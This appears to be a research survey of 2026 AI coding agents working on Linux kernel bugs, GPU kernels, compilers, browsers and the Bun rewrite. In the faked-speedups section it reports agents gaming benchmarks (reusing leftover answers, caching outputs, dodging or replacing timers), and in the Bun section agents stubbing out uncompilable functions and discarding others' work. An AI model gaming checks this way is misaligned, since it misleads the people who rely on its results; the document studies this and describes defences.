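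Writing a correct fix was a bigger obstacle than finding the fault. The two new agents edited at least one of the right files for more than 60% of the bugs. kGym's simpler prompting method fixed none of the 80 bugs when it was given the names of the files to change, and only two when it was also given the names of the functions. The location was of little use without knowledge of the unwritten rules a fix had to follow, such as the order in which code must take locks or which part of the kernel may free an object.

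These results do not show that agents became worse after Live-kBench, because the 80 bugs come from the roughly one fifth of fixes that needed more than one version, so the first human attempt at each also needed changes. The agents also could not compile their patches or rerun the crash, which Bai and colleagues say may have lowered the scores. In Live-kBench, such feedback barely increased the number of equivalent patches, which suggests that its absence mattered less here than it would in a test that checks only whether the crash stops.

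In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious security vulnerabilities under varying instructions. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. Their patches often covered only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers deliberately chose complex flaws. Six are too few to give a general failure rate, but the mistakes resemble those other models made in the kernel benchmarks.

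Agents can already produce kernel patches in large numbers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated pipeline that, in one run, confirmed 948 Linux flaws that let an ordinary user gain full control of a machine, and generated a patch for each. The run, including finding the flaws, cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. This job was far larger than any of the benchmarks, and the agents also had to find the bugs themselves. However, the total counts every patch generated, whether or not it was accepted.

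The benchmarks also leave out many crashes that agents would meet in practice. Live-kBench keeps only bugs that its machines can reproduce within five attempts. In the survey by Bai and colleagues, 27% of the fixed bugs had no reproducer. The share was 45% among concurrency bugs, which depend on the order of parallel operations. Without a reproducer, neither the agent nor the benchmark could check a patch by trying to trigger the crash again. Only 34% of the fixed bugs had both a reproducer written in C and a fix of at most 50 lines, in one file, that maintainers accepted without revision.

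Even imperfect drafts from agents could speed up repairs. The median bug in the survey took 35 days from its first crash until syzbot confirmed the fix, and on average about half of that time passed before anyone posted a patch. Rounds of revision visible on the kernel's mailing lists took only 4% of the time. An agent that drafts a patch in 40 minutes could considerably shorten the wait for a first patch, but revision would take longer if its drafts were worse than those developers post now.

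## Agents writing GPU kernels

An agent speeding up a GPU kernel gets much more complete feedback than one repairing a Linux crash. A slower version of the kernel already exists and gives the right answer for any input, so a test can compare the outputs and speeds of the two versions. In 2026, agents that worked for days without help produced kernels slightly faster than the best ones experts had written for the same chip. People still chose which computations to speed up and built the tests. Agents repeatedly found ways to cheat on those tests.

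### The job in one example

Suppose a language model multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, then applies an activation function that replaces every negative number in the result with zero. A simple program does this with two kernels. The first multiplies the matrices and writes the result to the GPU's main memory. The second reads the result back, replaces the negative numbers and writes it again.

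A fused kernel does both steps before writing anything, which saves one write and one read of the matrix. At two bytes per number, the matrix takes up 34 MB, so fusion avoids moving 67 MB. This saves about 8 microseconds on a GPU that moves 8 terabytes per second. The multiplication itself needs about 137 billion operations, which take 137 microseconds at a thousand trillion operations per second, so fusion shortens the job by only about 6%.

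Fusion helps much more when both steps require little computation. If the first step only doubles each number, two separate kernels move the matrix four times and a fused kernel moves it twice, which halves the time. Engineers call such work memory-bound because moving the data takes longer than calculating. Large matrix multiplications are usually compute-bound, and speeding them up requires better use of the chip's arithmetic units.

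A faster kernel may also add numbers in a different order, which can change the result because computers round after each addition. In the 16-bit format FP16, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so adding 1 twice leaves 2,048 unchanged. Adding the two ones first gives 2,050. Tests therefore accept any output that differs from the original program's by no more than a set amount, called the numerical tolerance.

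### Scoring correctness and speed

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most widely used test of this skill. It has 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a standard library for building AI models: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel can fuse, and 50 complete model architectures. The benchmark runs the original and the AI's version on five random inputs, compares the outputs and measures the running times. Its score, fast_p, is the share of tasks for which the AI's version is correct and more than p times faster than PyTorch.

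Take five invented results:

| Kernel | Correct | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3.0 |
| B | Yes | 1.4 |
| C | Yes | 1.1 |
| D | Yes | 0.8 |
| E | No | 12.0 |

Four of the five kernels are correct, so fast₀ is 80%. Kernel E is incorrect, so it doesn't count at any threshold. Three of the correct kernels are also faster than the original, so fast₁ is 60%. Only A is more than twice as fast, so fast₂ is 20%.

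Other studies report an average speedup. METR uses the geometric mean and counts a task as 1 if no attempt beat the original program. For these results, the average is (3.0 × 1.4 × 1.1 × 1 × 1)^(1/5), or 1.36. If a faulty test accepted kernel E, the average would rise to 2.23, so one fake speedup can contribute more than all the real ones together.

### Early results

In February 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on their first attempt on 12% of KernelBench's single operations, 36% of its sequences of operations and 12% of its full architectures. When Ouyang and colleagues let models revise their code using error messages and timings, the rates rose to 43%, 72% and 18%.

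METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), published in the same month, showed how much the results depended on the harness and the budget. METR removed 45 flawed tasks, added 14 based on newer AI models, and gave most models 300 attempts per task, at a cost of up to $35. The best kernels from any model achieved an average speedup of 2.01x, compared with 1.05x in the original KernelBench results. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the savings from faster code covered the cost of optimising a task after an average of 27 hours of running it on an Nvidia H100.

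METR did not conclude that agents could automate kernel engineering. Its tasks started from plain PyTorch code, whereas it estimates that leading AI companies spend about five engineer-years optimising each model architecture. Its agents also failed to adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints. FlashAttention is a family of expert-written kernels for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each word to the others.

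Two agent systems have since written correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes a system whose kernels were faster than PyTorch on every task. On the single operations, the kernels from the system in PyTorch's *KernelAgent* were on average 1.56 times as fast as those from PyTorch's automatic compiler.

### Faked speedups

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make common operations run 10 to 100 times faster than in PyTorch. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. Users who tried its kernels soon reported problems, and one measured a threefold slowdown. In a post reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited a reader called main_horse with finding that the system had cheated. The system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the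 correctness check.

Lucas Beyer of OpenAI also found a bug in Sakana's code. In a post quoted in Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, Beyer added that the wildly different results from Sakana's two benchmark runs should have been a warning. METR had caught one suspiciously fast kernel in its own study. It believes the kernel requested an empty block of memory for its output and received the block where the reference program had just left the correct answer, so it could return that answer without calculating anything.

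Sakana apologised and tightened its tests. A later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reported an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times after excluding tasks with exploitable flaws. Some cheating kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster.

Agents built on better models still cheated. In *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia researchers ran an agent on every task in a new benchmark and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for cheating. Some kernels computed the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned a stored copy whenever the benchmark timed them. Others moved the work to a part of the GPU's schedule that the timer didn't cover, or replaced the timing function itself. In one case, the first pass filled in the correct output,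 but the sequence of operations the GPU recorded left out the real work, so the timed replays finished quickly without computing anything.

The benchmark now gives each run fresh inputs at new memory addresses, checks that the timing functions are unchanged, and has an AI model read every submission. People also review each kernel before it becomes a new baseline, because agents occasionally find tricks that the automatic checks miss.

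An unfair baseline can inflate a speedup even when the agent does not cheat. *KernelBench* specifies its problems in 32-bit numbers, but agents can often use TF32, a less precise format that the hardware multiplies faster. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) identifies this mismatch as the largest source of inflated speedups. When the baseline was fair, models rarely beat it on compute-bound operations, but they could still beat ordinary PyTorch by fusing memory-bound operations.

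Very small tasks also gave misleading timings, because fixed overheads could take longer than the computation. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* therefore enlarged the inputs. One activation task now takes about 7 milliseconds instead of 0.013.

### Comparing kernels with the hardware limit

A speedup depends as much on the old kernel as on the new one. To get a fixed target, SOL-ExecBench estimates the shortest time in which the chip could do the work:

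limit = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

One of its examples is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, taken from a language model. The fused computation moves about 126 MB of data and performs about 427 operations per byte. On an Nvidia B200, moving the data takes 0.016 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so the computation cannot finish in less than 0.06 milliseconds.

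If T is a kernel's running time, B the baseline's and L the limit, the benchmark's score is

S = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the chip's speed limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67. In tests of an agent's kernels, Edward Lin's team found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the limit (r = 0.10). Some kernels were ten times faster than PyTorch but still more than ten times slower than the chip allowed.

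The limit also helps to catch cheating, because a kernel that appears to beat it needs an explanation. Such a kernel may still be legitimate. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) notes that a kernel using 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic can run faster than a limit estimated for 32-bit arithmetic.

The standard "faster than an expert" varies just as much. *KernelShift* (2026) tested agents on a similar problem, writing kernels for Arm processors rather than GPUs. Claude Opus 4.8's kernels were on average 2.6 times as fast as the expert versions in ncnn and 1.8 times as fast as those in llama.cpp, two open-source libraries where the experts' code reached 7–8% of the hardware limit. In KleidiAI, where the experts' code reached 43%, the model's kernels were only 0.7 times as fast as the experts'. That comparison covers just six kernels, but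 it suggests that agents gain most where experts have put in the least work.

*FastKernels* (2026) instead compares agents' kernels with those already used in production software. It also requires the same interface, so a developer can copy a successful kernel straight into the existing system.

### Long searches and production use

*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a search at Nvidia that ran for seven days without human intervention. In April 2026, Nvidia and the coding-tool company Cursor reported a three-week run on the SOL-ExecBench problems (Wilson Lin, Modi and colleagues, *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*). Meta already uses its system in production, and the technical paper *KernelEvolve* (2025) gives results for individual kernels.

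| Source | Hardware | Compared with | Result | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Nvidia B200 | Best expert attention kernels, cuDNN and FlashAttention-4 | Up to 3.5% and 10.5% faster | Tests, hardware manuals and existing expert code |
| Wilson Lin and colleagues | 27 Nvidia B200s | PyTorch code optimised by a single agent | 38% faster on average | Problems, benchmark, and a file of rules and tests |
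| Meta | Nvidia GPUs | An ads model with compiled code and vendor libraries | Over 60% more inference throughput | Target operation, performance goals and hardware documents |
| *KernelEvolve* | Nvidia, AMD and Meta chips | PyTorch | 1.25 to 17 times faster | The same |

The smallest gains in the table are the most impressive, because experts had spent months optimising both attention kernels for that chip. Nvidia's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. At each step, the kernel had been checking whether it needed to rescale its running result, which forced groups of threads to wait for one another. The agent's biggest single improvement was to remove this check and make the kernel rescale every time, multiplying by one when no change was needed. This increased speed by 8.1% in one form of attention and 1.6% in another.

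The agent had the expert kernels among its reference material, so it was improving on human work. Its advantage was also uneven. On short inputs in one form of attention, the difference from the expert kernels was within measurement noise. In a separate test on an older H100 chip, with about 11 hours per task, the agent beat the expert reference on 60% of the workloads for one kernel but only 10.5% for another.

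In the Cursor run, the agents beat the baseline on 149 of the 235 problems. Their median score was 0.56, so a typical kernel closed only about a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the hardware limit. On matrix multiplication, which experts have optimised intensively, the agents' kernel reached 86% of the speed of Nvidia's own library. A month later, *WarpSpeed Just Beat Cursor* (2026), by the developers of another system, reported that their system had beaten the baselines on 90% of the problems after one day, with an average speedup of 2.24.

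### Replacing human guidance during the search

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), people wrote the rules and tests but neither read nor edited the kernels. They stepped in when progress stalled, usually to suggest a more aggressive strategy or supply a reference the agents had failed to find.

Nvidia's system has an automatic supervisor for this job, which reviews the search when it stalls and proposes new directions. Chen and colleagues switched it off in a test on two other kernels. After the same 24 hours of searching, one kernel took almost twice as long to run as it did with the supervisor, and the other took about 50% longer. Removing the manuals and expert code made the kernels only 2% and 14% slower, although the model may have known much of that material from training. The harness can therefore provide some of the guidance that people give during a search.

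A CUDA kernel contest at the MLSys 2026 conference accepted both fully autonomous and human-guided entries. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, report that their fully autonomous entry won first place for one type of kernel and their human-guided entry took second. The guidance was mostly single sentences, such as telling the agent which performance counter to look at. The contest had a separate mode for each approach, so the two placings may not be directly comparable. Another team's human-assisted kernels were faster than its fully automatic ones on all five tasks, but the team used a different search program for the automatic entries.

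### What remains for people

This work suits autonomous agents because the original program is an exact specification, feedback arrives quickly, and little is lost when an attempt fails. Nobody helped the agents during the Nvidia and Cursor searches, so both came close to autonomous completion. But the brief included a test system that experts had put considerable work into building and protecting against cheating.

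Someone also has to decide what is worth optimising. One of the Cursor agents' attention kernels was 84% faster than an expert-written one, but in a working system the first word of a response arrived only 3% sooner. The operation takes up just 2–5% of the time needed to process a prompt, so an 84% speedup would shorten processing by at most about 2.3%. The reported 3% may include measurement noise or reflect a larger speedup at those settings. At Meta, an engineer chooses the operation, the hardware and the performance goal before the agent starts.

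Unusual input sizes can expose faults that a benchmark misses. Suppose a kernel processes 128 columns at a time and receives a matrix with 1,000. After seven full blocks, 104 columns remain, and a badly written kernel may skip them or read past the end of the matrix. KernelBench tests each task at only one size. Nvidia's attention kernel was tested more broadly, on 80 combinations of size and settings, most of which had not been used in the search. It ran faster than cuDNN on 68 of them and faster than FlashAttention-4 on 74. AMD's *AgentKernelArena* still lists unusual sizes and numerical stability among the difficulties agents face.

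Numerical safety is harder to test because small errors may not matter until after many operations. KernelBench allowed an absolute error of 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass if the correct outputs were all smaller than that. *The FM Agent* (2025) reduced the tolerance to 0.0001 to reflect production needs more closely. METR points out that engineers also check whether the whole model still performs well and whether its training remains stable. These checks take much longer than timing one kernel, which removes some of the advantage of quick, repeated testing.

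Keeping kernels up to date with new chips takes people a lot of work, which is one of the best reasons to use agents. Meta estimates in its paper that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel for one platform, and that new hardware makes much of that work obsolete every 12 to 18 months. A missing kernel can be worse than a slow one. When Meta's own chip lacked kernels for preparing data, a separate group of servers had to do that step, and the extra network traffic added 10–20 milliseconds to each request.

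Public AI models were not trained on code for Meta's chips, so engineers give the agent manuals and examples, and it writes the kernels from those. Meta says this shifts the work on a new chip from writing thousands of kernels to preparing a set of documents. But if nobody has read the code, an engineer who later has to trace a numerical fault will have to work through an unfamiliar program or have another agent explain it.

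## Large programs built by agents left to run

A compiler or a web browser has hundreds of parts that must fit together, unlike a GPU kernel, which is short enough to test in seconds. In 2026, several teams left groups of agents running for days or weeks to build these larger programs. The agents wrote the code, and most of the programs became usable for some purpose. People chose the goals, built the tests and, in most cases, changed the agents' setup partway through. Outsiders who compiled and examined two of the programs found serious faults in both.

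### A C compiler in two weeks

The project with the most detailed record is a compiler for C, the language most of Linux is written in. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 write it in Rust, and published the result in February 2026. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000 in model fees.

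The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It could also build the database PostgreSQL, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access and used no libraries except Rust's standard library.

Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

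### How the agents shared the work

A coding agent normally stops when it has finished part of a job or has a question. Carlini's harness ran each agent in an endless loop, starting a new session with the same prompt as soon as the last one ended. The prompt contained the goal and instructions to split the problem into small pieces, record progress, choose the next piece and continue until the result was perfect. One agent accidentally ended its loop by killing the program that ran the loop.

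Each session started in a fresh container with no memory of earlier sessions, so the agents kept notes on the project's status in the shared repository. These notes often listed approaches that had failed.

To claim a task, an agent added a text file to a folder in that repository, for example `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system Git exposed the clash, and the second had to choose another. The first agent then worked in its own copy of the code, merged in the changes other agents had made meanwhile, uploaded the result and deleted the text file. The changes often conflicted, but the agents could resolve the conflicts themselves.

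No agent managed the others, and most took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. But Carlini gave some agents special roles. One merged duplicate code, which language models tend to produce, and another wrote documentation. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the speed of the programs it produced, and the overall design of the code.

Carlini also had to design the tests around the agents' limitations. Long test output crowds useful information out of a model's context, so the tests printed only a few lines and saved the rest in a searchable log. The agents also had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so a fast mode ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent ran the same sample every time, so it could detect when its latest change had broken something. The samples differed between agents, and sixteen independent samples of 10% together cover about 81% of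 the tests.

### Finding faults with a trusted compiler

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. This division of labour stopped working with the Linux kernel, because compiling it is a single huge job. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

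Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that people have developed since 1987. A new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler, then combined them into one kernel. If that kernel worked, the fault was not in the randomly chosen files. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again.

If the new compiler mistranslates one file among 2,000, compiling 1,000 files with it and the rest with GCC shows which half contains the bad file. If the kernel fails, the bad file is among those 1,000, and if it works, the file is in the other half. Each further build halves the number of files left to check, so the search takes at most 11 builds, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. Checking the files one by one could take almost 2,000.

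Random selection also let the agents fix different bugs at the same time. If 20 of the 2,000 files are bad, a random batch of 100 contains one of them on average, and the chance that two agents' batches share a bad file is about 5%. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together. Simple halving can miss these, because each half works once the pair is split. Finding them also required delta debugging, which tests many combinations of smaller groups.

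As in the tests of GPU kernels, the verifier was a comparison with an existing program. It checked only whether the Linux kernel worked, not how fast the compiled code ran.

### What Carlini contributed

Carlini describes the agents as working "without active human intervention". That is true of the individual sessions, but over the two weeks Carlini supplied a good deal:

| Human input | What Carlini provided |
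|---|---|
| Goal | A C compiler written from scratch, compatible with GCC and able to compile the Linux kernel |
| Design choices | Support for several processor families, and an internal program format that allows several rounds of optimisation |
| Tests | Existing compiler test suites, plus build scripts and checks for open-source programs |
| Further tests | Checks aimed at mistakes Carlini saw the agents making |
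| Feedback | Short test output, searchable logs and the fast test mode |
| Regression checks | An automatic pipeline to stop new changes from breaking old features |
| GCC comparison | The harness that isolated faulty files in the kernel |
| Roles | Instructions for the agents that handled duplicates, speed, design and documentation |

Carlini kept adding to the setup after the agents had started. The regression checks came near the end, when new features had begun to break existing ones, and the GCC comparison came when all 16 agents were stuck. Carlini writes that most of the effort went into tests, environment and feedback. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a critic who similarly said that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way around the kernel problem.

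So although the agents wrote the compiler, they did not complete the project on their own. Nobody repeated the run without the GCC comparison, so it is unclear whether the agents would eventually have managed to compile the kernel without it. Finding a fault by repeatedly halving the search space is a standard method that was surely in the model's training data, but none of the 16 agents had set up such a search by the time Carlini stepped in.

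### Faults in the finished compiler

An x86 computer starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code for this stage to 32 KB. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 KB, so it calls GCC for this part. The agents had also begun an assembler, which turns a compiler's output into machine code, and a linker, which joins the pieces into one program. Both were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's versions for the demonstration. Programs built with the new compiler ran more slowly than programs GCC built with all its optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to get several of these problems fixed, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6.

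Anthropic released the code, so outsiders could check all this. Within hours, users reported that the example in the instructions, a program that prints "Hello world", did not compile on fresh installations of two common Linux systems. The compiler was looking for some standard files in the wrong place.

*CCC vs GCC* (2026) describes a more thorough test from the same week. The compiler processed all 2,844 C files in a standard configuration of Linux 6.9 without an error, but linking then failed with 40,784 errors because the compiler had written some of the kernel's internal tables incorrectly. Carlini, however, reports a kernel that starts. The results may differ because the tests used different kernel settings, assemblers and linkers, or versions of the compiler, which agents were still changing.

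The same tester used the compiler to build SQLite, a small database. The build returned correct results for every query and passed five tests meant to crash it. But a benchmark that took 10 seconds with an unoptimised GCC build took more than two hours, or 737 times as long. Almost all of that time was spent on a single query, which ran 158,129 times slower. Without that query, the benchmark would have run about nine times slower than with GCC.

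The most likely explanation for the slow query is a mistranslation that makes SQLite search row by row but still find the right answer. *CCC vs GCC* instead attributes the slowness to inefficient code repeated a billion times. Repetition cannot explain it, because if every step takes ten times as long, the whole query takes ten times as long, however many steps there are. The GCC version also finished in 0.047 seconds, which is too fast for a billion steps, so it was probably using a much quicker search. A test that compares only answers would not detect the mistranslation.

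Jones (2026), in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that the compiler handled correct C well but was very poor at detecting mistakes in faulty code, and that at least one of its optimisations did nothing. Jones attributes the first weakness to training data, since most published C code is correct. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, compares the compiler's quality to that of an early version by a strong undergraduate team. He writes that several of its design choices seem aimed at passing tests, and he doubts that it will work well on code unlike its test suite.

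Lattner also found nothing new in the design, and thinks Claude in effect translated large parts of GCC and LLVM into Rust. The project is therefore better evidence that agents can assemble a large, well-understood system than that they can design an unfamiliar one. Much engineering work consists of assembling well-understood systems.

### Two browsers, with and without a swarm

Cursor had tried something larger a few weeks earlier. In January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that agents had worked for a week without human intervention and built a web browser that "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). The browser, FastRender, could display pages from Wikipedia and CNN, but the agents had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, because their engine for it was unfinished.

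Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, explained the method in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). About 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Planning agents split the work among worker agents with as little overlap as possible, so most changes did not conflict. Lin could stop a run but not give it new instructions, so the longest run, which lasted about a week, was more clearly unattended than Carlini's project.

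However, the whole project took about three weeks, and Lin contributed a lot outside the runs. Lin divided the work on the browser into separate streams, supplied the official web standards, and had the agents compare screenshots of their pages with correct images. The instructions did not say which parts the agents had to write themselves. The agents took page-layout code from an existing library. One agent also brought in an existing JavaScript engine because the agents assigned to write one had not finished.

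Two days after Cursor published its account, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the browser did not compile. Trying to compile it produced 34 errors, and none of the last 100 versions compiled cleanly. Cursor soon fixed this and added instructions, and *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) reported successfully building and running the browser.

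Lin told Willison that the errors were a deliberate trade-off, because requiring every change to compile would have held up thousands of agents. The number of errors stayed steady because agents usually fixed them within a few changes. That may be a sensible way to keep many agents working at once, but anyone who wants to use the program still needs a version that works.

The code would also be hard to maintain. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm has measured, and estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in good code. The firm sells the tool that produced this score. The article also cites an estimate that the agents used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

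The critic who could not compile FastRender then built a browser with one agent, steering it throughout. The work took three days and produced 20,000 lines of Rust, compared with more than a million for FastRender, and used no outside Rust libraries. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) reports installing the browser and being impressed. A person's guidance seems to have replaced a great deal of computing, although FastRender aimed to cover far more of the web.

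### A browser from someone who never read the code

A later project involved much less human input. In October 2026 the programmer Senko Rašić told Claude to build a browser called SWB and listed websites it should handle, such as the BBC, Wikipedia and GitHub. In *AI is building me a web browser* (2026), Rašić reports refusing to make any technical decisions and answering every technical question from the agent by telling it to do whatever it recommended. Rašić does not read Rust and has never looked at the code.

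The agent could not copy code from other browsers, but it could run small experiments in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, and match the results. On the BBC's page, its browser placed all 2,745 elements within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. Chromium served as the same kind of verifier as GCC did for Carlini, except that here the agent set up the individual tests.

After seven weeks the browser had about 400,000 lines of Rust, plus 500,000 lines of tests. Rašić uses it to read websites, although it still has trouble with complex web applications. The work ran on the spare capacity of a $100-a-month subscription and would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at the usual price per token.

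Rašić did step in once. In the first few days the main agent started many helpers at once, which edited the same files and then spent their effort resolving the conflicts. Rašić ordered it to work on one feature at a time, and the project has gone smoothly since. With that exception, SWB comes closer to being completed autonomously than the compiler did, because its user accepts the result for a real, if undemanding, purpose. The only evidence besides the public code is Rašić's own account. How much of the improvement over FastRender comes from the working method cannot be determined, because SWB's main model, Claude Opus 5.5, is much newer.

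### Rewriting a program that already exists

Rewriting a program in another language has an advantage over writing a new one, because the old version defines what the new one should do. Bun, which Anthropic owns, runs JavaScript outside a browser. It had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig and frequent memory errors of a kind that Rust's compiler can often prevent. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it in Rust. In May 2026 agents using an early version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days.

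*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the human's part in unusual detail. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, read through the resulting guide, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One agent then wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the change, looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers caught memory errors in code that compiled successfully.

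The first attempts went badly. Some agents ran Git commands that hid or discarded other agents' work. When 64 agents set out to clear about 16,000 compiler errors, some cheated by replacing the functions that would not compile with empty ones. Sumner corrected the instructions each time. Sumner wrote almost none of the code but spent most of the 11 days reading output and adjusting the process, so the run was supervised.

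Bun's existing tests made this possible. They contain about a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version unchanged. On 14 May they passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. In July, Willison examined a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the Rust version of Bun inside it (*Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, 2026), so by that measure the agents' work was good enough to run on millions of computers.

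In October the company Prime Intellect used its coding agent, Prime Agent, to rewrite the agent's own code from TypeScript to Rust. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 agents worked on it over two weeks. Tests ran the old and new versions side by side on the same input and compared what each displayed, what it recorded and what it sent to the language model. People built this verification system and helped the lead agent set priorities and make decisions. Most of the remaining bugs were found only when the company's staff used the program.

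Hidden dependence on old behaviour is more dangerous in a live service, because customers may rely on quirks that no test covers. *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the rewrite from Python to Rust of the service that connects customers' programs to Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the service's core in about a week, but confirming that the new service behaved like the old one took longer. Anthropic used the running Python service as the reference, and teams of agents tracked down and fixed the differences. Anthropic argues that in systems like this, writing the code has become easier than verifying it.

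### What one success can prove

The four projects with the most complete figures differ widely in size and cost:

| Program | Duration | Agents at once | Rust code | Estimated model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 2 weeks | 16 | 100,000 lines | $20,000 |
| FastRender | Longest run about 1 week | Up to 2,000 | Over 1 million lines | Several million dollars |
| Bun | 11 days | 64 | Over 1 million lines added | $165,000 |
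| SWB | 7 weeks | Mostly one | 400,000 lines, plus tests | $7,000–10,000 |

A working program proves that agents can build it under the conditions described, but it is weak evidence of how often they would succeed. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. If 20 teams each tried a project with that success rate, the chance that at least one would have a success to report is 64%. Benchmarks such as MirrorCode give better estimates of success rates because they also count failures.

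Most case reports leave out failures, which companies that sell AI models or coding tools have little reason to publish. Carlini's report covers them better than most, because it describes what the earlier models could not do. But it omits how many runs of Opus 4.6 came before the successful one and how much of Carlini's time the project took. Without the second figure, readers cannot compare the $20,000 with the cost of a human team.

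Case reports also tend to appear before maintenance has begun. Rašić had seen no maintenance problems in SWB after seven weeks, a short time for a browser. Bun has a longer public record. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's agent account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. He also found that the project had made no stable release for 11 weeks, although Sumner had announced one for 7 July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists repeated postponements until 17 August, by which time the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests.

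The number of those pull requests nearly doubled in 18 days, so the agents were proposing changes much faster than the project was accepting or rejecting them. Many of the pull requests may still contain useful fixes, and software releases are often late.

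## AI-assisted work in the Linux kernel project

Like Bun, the Linux kernel project struggles to keep up with AI-generated changes, but its review process is stricter. AI tools now find many of the kernel's bugs and write some of its patches, but a named person has to submit every patch and take responsibility for it. The rules therefore don't allow AI systems to complete patches on their own, although nobody can stop a developer from submitting an AI-written patch without reading it.

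### How a change enters Linux

Kernel developers review most changes by email. A developer sends the first version of a patch, v1, to the mailing list for the part of the kernel it affects, such as networking or memory management. Maintainers and other specialists reply with objections, the developer posts v2, and this continues until a maintainer accepts or rejects the patch. The maintainer adds accepted patches to a separate copy of the kernel's source code, called a tree. Torvalds merges the maintainers' trees into the official version during a merge window of about two weeks. He then publishes a release candidate, which should contain mostly fixes, about once a week until the new version is ready.

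Everyone who writes a patch or passes it on adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The line also shows whom to ask if something breaks. For example, in July Brauner (2026) signed *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, a short change to the project's rules on AI. Three other developers added "Reviewed-by" lines, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, signed it last.

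### What reviewers ask for

Benchmarks for kernel repair mostly test whether a patch stops a crash, but reviewers ask for much more. In *Beyond Crash-to-Patch*, Bai and Zhang (2026) traced the history of 6,946 fixed syzbot bugs through the mailing lists. For 1,099 of these bugs, developers posted more than one version of the fix, making 1,600 revisions in total. Before 78.3% of these revisions, reviewers had made substantive comments on the earlier version.

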